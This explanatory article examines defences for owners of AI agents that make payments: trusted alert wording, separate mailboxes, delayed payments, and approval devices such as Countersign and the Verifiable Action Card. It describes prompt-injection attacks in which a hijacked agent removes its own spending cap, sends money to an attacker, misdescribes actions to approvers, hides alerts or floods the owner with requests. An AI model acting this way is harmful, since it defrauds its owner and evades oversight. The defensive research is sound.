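| Permission | What a hijacked agent could do with it | Safer arrangement |
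|---|---|---|
| Change the owner's contact details | Send later alerts to an outsider | Accept changes only from a device the owner registered earlier |
| Create mail filters | Hide alerts that arrive later | The agent proposes a filter and the owner creates it |
| Read security messages | Use the login and reset codes in them | Send these messages to a mailbox the agent can't open |
| Delete security messages | Remove the warning | Use the same separate mailbox |
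| Operate the owner's stop route | Cancel genuine payments, or make it look as though the owner has responded | Give the agent its own way to report a problem |
| Register a new device | Act as the owner | Require a code that reaches the owner by another route |
| Edit the gateway's rules | Exempt its own payments | Keep the rules on the gateway's machine, under a separate login |

Breckenridge and colleagues showed that even permission to read email, which looks the most harmless, can be dangerous. They gave an agent access to an email account and to a cryptocurrency wallet from the company Circle, with a $10 spending cap. Changing the cap required a code that Circle emailed to the owner. They asked the agent only to summarise the inbox, but injected emails led it to request the change, find the code and remove its own cap. The attack worked at least once on seven of the ten models they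 tested, and in one full run the agent went on to send $1,000 to the attacker's address.

After Breckenridge and colleagues reported this, Circle added a warning to its documentation against ever giving an AI agent unrestricted access to the owner's email account. The researchers consider the warning sensible but doubt that it will work, because it relies on users to limit access, and users give agents broad access for convenience.

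A separate mailbox for security messages is easier for the owner, who can still let the agent manage ordinary mail. The agent must not be able to reset the separate mailbox's password through the ordinary mailbox. If the owner wants the agent to pass on alerts, the gateway can send the agent copies without codes or working buttons.

An agent that notices a suspicious payment should be able to report it. The gateway can then freeze the payment, but it should record that the request came from the agent and keep sending reminders to the owner. If the agent could press the owner's Stop button, a hijacked agent could cancel one payment in the owner's name. The gateway might then send fewer reminders about another pending payment, because the owner appeared to be paying attention.

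Device registration is easiest to overlook when an owner first sets up the gateway. If nobody has registered a phone yet, a hijacked agent could register its own device and answer the alerts. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway accepts an owner's first device only with a single-use code that the owner receives outside the agent.

### Why the wording has to come from the action

European payment law addresses a similar problem. A customer who enters a code to approve a payment may see one payee on screen while the bank receives an order to pay another. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore requires "dynamic linking" for online payments that need strong authentication. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the approval code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

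The regulation also requires banks to protect the information that the payer sees throughout the process. Otherwise, a code could be tied to the right payment while the screen described the wrong one. If the payer approves the payment on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must use separate secure environments on it and check that nobody has altered the device or its software. The rule does not prescribe a technical design, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the payer's device need not compute the code.

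The rule covers approvals, but the reasoning also applies to an alert about a held payment. If the agent writes "$2,000 to our usual printer", the owner is checking the agent's description, which may not match where the money is going. The gateway should take the amount and account number from the stored action, and check its own records before adding that the company has never paid this account. It also shouldn't rely on the payee's name, since payees may choose their own.

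An amount and a payee are enough for most payments, but alerts about other actions need different details. Kodathala and colleagues describe an owner who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent has been hijacked and tries to copy an outsider as well, but its description of the request mentions only the boss. They showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw a card written by the gateway, whose title named both recipients.

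The gateway writes its cards by fixed rules. The title lists every recipient. The card shows invisible characters and flags unusually long text so that the agent can't push the important part off the screen. Names the agent chose appear in a separate section, so they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The agent's explanation goes in a closed box marked as untrusted.

#### How much trusted wording helped

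Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of this wording with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing attacks on agents. They tested 609 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. In each, the agent requested the action the attacker wanted but described it as the user's task. A program standing in for the owner compared that description with the task and decided whether to approve the request.

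The attack succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's own description and 3% of the time with the gateway's card. All of the successes with the card were actions that the rules allowed without asking anyone. The 3% is a best case, because the program checking the card compared every detail with the correct answer, which no person would do as reliably.

The card also helps only if the owner doesn't rely on the agent's explanation. When the researchers modelled an owner who trusted the explanation whenever it was on the screen, the card made no difference and attacks again succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5%. A text message about a held payment should therefore leave out the agent's explanation. An owner who wants to know the reason can ask somebody at the company or look at the invoice.

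Some agent products already let a language model approve actions in the owner's place, so a further test put 15 current models from nine companies in that role. It used 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description. Every model did better when it saw the gateway's card, and the overall refusal rate for harmful requests rose to 98%.

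Along with this improvement, the card led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none with the agent's description. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholder text where the contents of a report or message would go. The card displayed the placeholder, and the models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. Real messages wouldn't contain placeholders, but they would contain other oddities that the agent's description would have hidden, so a gateway that shows owners the full details will probably get more questions from them.

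### From approvals to delays

These experiments are only indirect evidence about delayed actions, because they included no human subjects and each test began with an approver already looking at the request. An owner whose agent has requested a payment with a 24-hour wait may be asleep, travelling or ignoring their phone. Better wording can help that owner recognise a bad payment, but it doesn't ensure that they receive the alert or open it.

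If owners recognised harmful requests as often as the language models did, then using the earlier invented figures for delivery, noticing in time and being able to stop an action, they would stop about 18% of attacks when the agent words the alert (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.30 × 0.95) and 59% when the gateway does. People may do much better or worse than the models. If the agent can suppress the alert, owners would stop none of the attacks with either wording.

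The experiments also didn't measure how often owners fail to respond. This gap matters little when an action needs approval, but it matters more for a delayed payment, which goes ahead if the owner does nothing.

#### A second device

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from sending the card to a phone. Trusted software that displayed the same card on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version let owners approve similar actions in advance.

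Despite that finding, an owner may still need the phone. The hijacked agent in these experiments could not tamper with the computer's display, so a card there was bound to work as well as one on a phone. The result may hold for an agent that can use only a mailbox, but an agent with wide control of the computer could cover or close the card. The researchers recommend a second device when the agent's computer may be compromised, or when the owner may later have to prove what they approved.

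Owners also carry their phones with them, an advantage during a delay that these tests couldn't measure. Someone who leaves the office at noon on Monday won't see a card on the office computer until Tuesday morning, perhaps minutes before the payment goes out.

#### Floods of requests

A hijacked agent can also send so many requests that the owner eventually approves a bad one. Without limits, this always worked on the simulated owner, who sometimes overlooked a wrong detail. The gateway's default limits allow one open request per session and six requests a minute, and lock the agent out after three refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time under these limits, because each request that reached the owner was another chance for a mistake.

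Delayed payments could do worse or better, depending on how much the Stop button cancels. Suppose a hijacked agent requests five payments on the same morning, and the owner independently misses each alert 30% of the time. If every payment needs its own Stop, at least one gets through 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If one press freezes everything the agent has requested, the attack succeeds only when the owner misses all five alerts, about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵).

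In practice, an owner who misses one alert is likely to miss others, and five alerts in a morning might lead the owner to mute the sender. The real figures would be less extreme, but the freeze should still cover every pending request. A limit on open requests is also useful, since a small company's agent has little reason to propose five new payees in one morning.

### The Verifiable Action Card and Countersign

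Two other designs show the owner trusted wording. One works inside the browser the agent is using, and the other moves the decision to a separate device.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built an approval card for agents that browse the web. When the agent is about to submit a form, the browser reads the recipient, amount and destination website from the form itself. It shows these in its own interface, where the web page can't change them, with Deny as the default. It also marks the request as high-risk if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or never asked for that kind of action. After the user approves, the browser checks the outgoing request and blocks it if the recipient or amount has changed.

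A test of the card used several language models and 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. With no confirmation step, 78% of attacks succeeded. An ordinary confirmation box, which took its wording from the button on the web page, only reduced that to 72%. No attacks succeeded with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no confirmation.

The zero shows that the card and the final check together caught every attack in the set. It doesn't show how many people would have heeded the warning, because a program again stood in for the user and refused every request that the card marked as high-risk. The comparison with the ordinary box is more informative, because it suggests that asking for confirmation achieves very little if an attacker can write the question.

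Countersign, a prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, is an app for a phone or for a Ledger, a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys. During set-up, the device creates a signing key that nobody can copy off it, and the manufacturer's certificate lets the service confirm this. To approve an action, the owner reads it in the app, then uses a fingerprint or face scan on the phone or presses a button on the Ledger. The device then signs that exact action. Software on the agent's computer can't forge the fingerprint or the signature.

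On Android, the service also requests a new report from Google with every approval to confirm that the app is genuine and the phone's system is unaltered. The app stops other programs from drawing over its screen. iPhones have no equivalent report, so security there depends on nobody having tampered with the system. There is no backup copy of the key, because an agent could steal or borrow it, so an owner who loses the device has to register a new one.

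| | Verifiable Action Card | Countersign |
|---|---|---|
| Where the owner sees the action | In the browser, on the agent's computer | On a phone or hardware wallet |
| Source of the details | The form the browser is about to submit | The action the service asks the owner to approve |
| Protection against a late change | The browser compares the outgoing request with the approved one | The signature is valid only for the approved action |
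| If the agent controls the whole computer | The card may fail | The agent still can't approve |
| If the owner is away from the computer | The owner doesn't see the card | The phone version can still reach the owner |
| Testing | 24 scenarios with a simulated user | Working versions on three devices, with no study of users |

For an agent confined to a browser, the Verifiable Action Card is cheaper and needs no new device. It suits a purchase that the owner is waiting to confirm, but works less well for a 24-hour wait because the web page may change or disappear before the payment is due. A gateway that has stored the payment doesn't need to return to the page.

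Countersign is the better starting point for delayed actions, but it would need changes because its security proof doesn't rule out an attacker who blocks alerts. The phone version should use the mobile network, so that a hijacked computer on the office Wi-Fi can't cut it off. A Ledger gets its internet access through a connected computer or phone, so it suits alerts only if the agent doesn't control that connection. An agent that operates the phone can't fake the owner's fingerprint but may be able to dismiss the notification.

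Ordinary login apps such as Duo and Microsoft Authenticator already use several of the same techniques, according to Breckenridge and colleagues, but they often fall back on texted codes or backups when the app isn't available. These apps also typically accept a tap on the screen, which other software can imitate. Both weaknesses matter less for an app that only delivers alerts and a Stop button, because a fake tap on Stop just delays a payment.

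### What current agents and payment systems do

Products that let agents spend money mostly ask the owner for approval beforehand, and do little to alert the owner to a payment that will happen unless they object. With Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, for example, an agent asks to spend up to a certain amount, and the owner approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. If the owner misses the request, it expires without a payment after 10 or 30 minutes (Link's help page gives both figures), so a hijacked agent gains nothing by hiding the notification.

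The wording of the approval request is a weaker point, because the agent supplies some of it. According to Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend*, the agent must write at least 100 characters explaining the purchase, which the customer reads when deciding whether to approve it. For a purchase with a single-use card, the agent also supplies the seller's name. Kodathala and colleagues' results suggest that owners who rely on such text would approve many purchases they didn't want.

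Link limits the damage by enforcing the approved amount, which an agent can raise only with a new approval. But the approval covers only the amount, and according to the help page, owners are responsible even if the agent buys a different product. Owners can disconnect the agent in the Link app without its cooperation, which also cancels its open requests and any unused cards.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, also uses the Link wallet, but Stripe says customers approve each total "directly in the chat interface". The announcement doesn't explain whether Link or Muse displays the approval request, or whether the customer must also confirm with a fingerprint. This matters because a hijacked agent that could both write the request and answer it in the chat could approve a purchase without the owner.

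Agents may not always need the owner's approval for every purchase. Stripe says in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that it plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents can act without further approval. Purchases within those limits would go through without the owner's review, so an alert the agent couldn't tamper with would become the owner's main chance to notice a hijacking.

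#### AP2 and purchases without the owner

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for how agents, shops and payment companies communicate, already allows for purchases like these. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires that the owner's consent screen run on ordinary software, not an AI model. If the owner is present, they see and approve the finished order. If the owner will be absent, they approve limits in advance, and the agent then signs each purchase itself.

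When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2, an agent couldn't change a fixed payee or get around a limit by disguising the amount. A total budget was less reliable because it worked only if the company using the protocol kept a running total. Without one, two payments that were each within the budget both went through, even if together they exceeded it.

After a purchase, the protocol sends receipts to the agent, the company that supplied the payment details and sometimes the card network. It doesn't specify an alert to the owner or a waiting period. An owner who set a $2,000 limit on Monday could first hear about Tuesday's purchase from the agent that made it. A company could add its own delay and alert, using the signed limits as a reliable record for writing the alert.

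Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, argues that payment systems still assume a person is present at checkout. These systems have limited support for software that spends on someone's behalf and for evidence of what that person wanted.

#### Toolkits for building agents

Companies that build their own agents often start from a toolkit that includes an approval step. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of these toolkits. They could test eight of the approval steps for changes after approval. In four of those, someone with access to the paused task or its stored history could change what the agent then did. They tested seven for floods of requests, and none limited the number. In five toolkits, a single model turn produced 20 requests waiting for approval.

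A company can fix much of this itself by storing the action on another machine and resuming it only from there. The toolkit's pause may not work as a security delay, because it often keeps the action in a place the agent can reach. A 24-hour wait would give a hijacked agent far longer to change the action than a quick approval does.

Owners of agents that already spend without asking can at least have their card issuer send a text about every payment to a phone the agent can't operate. Most of those texts will arrive after the purchase, so the owner will have to dispute an unwanted payment instead of stopping it.
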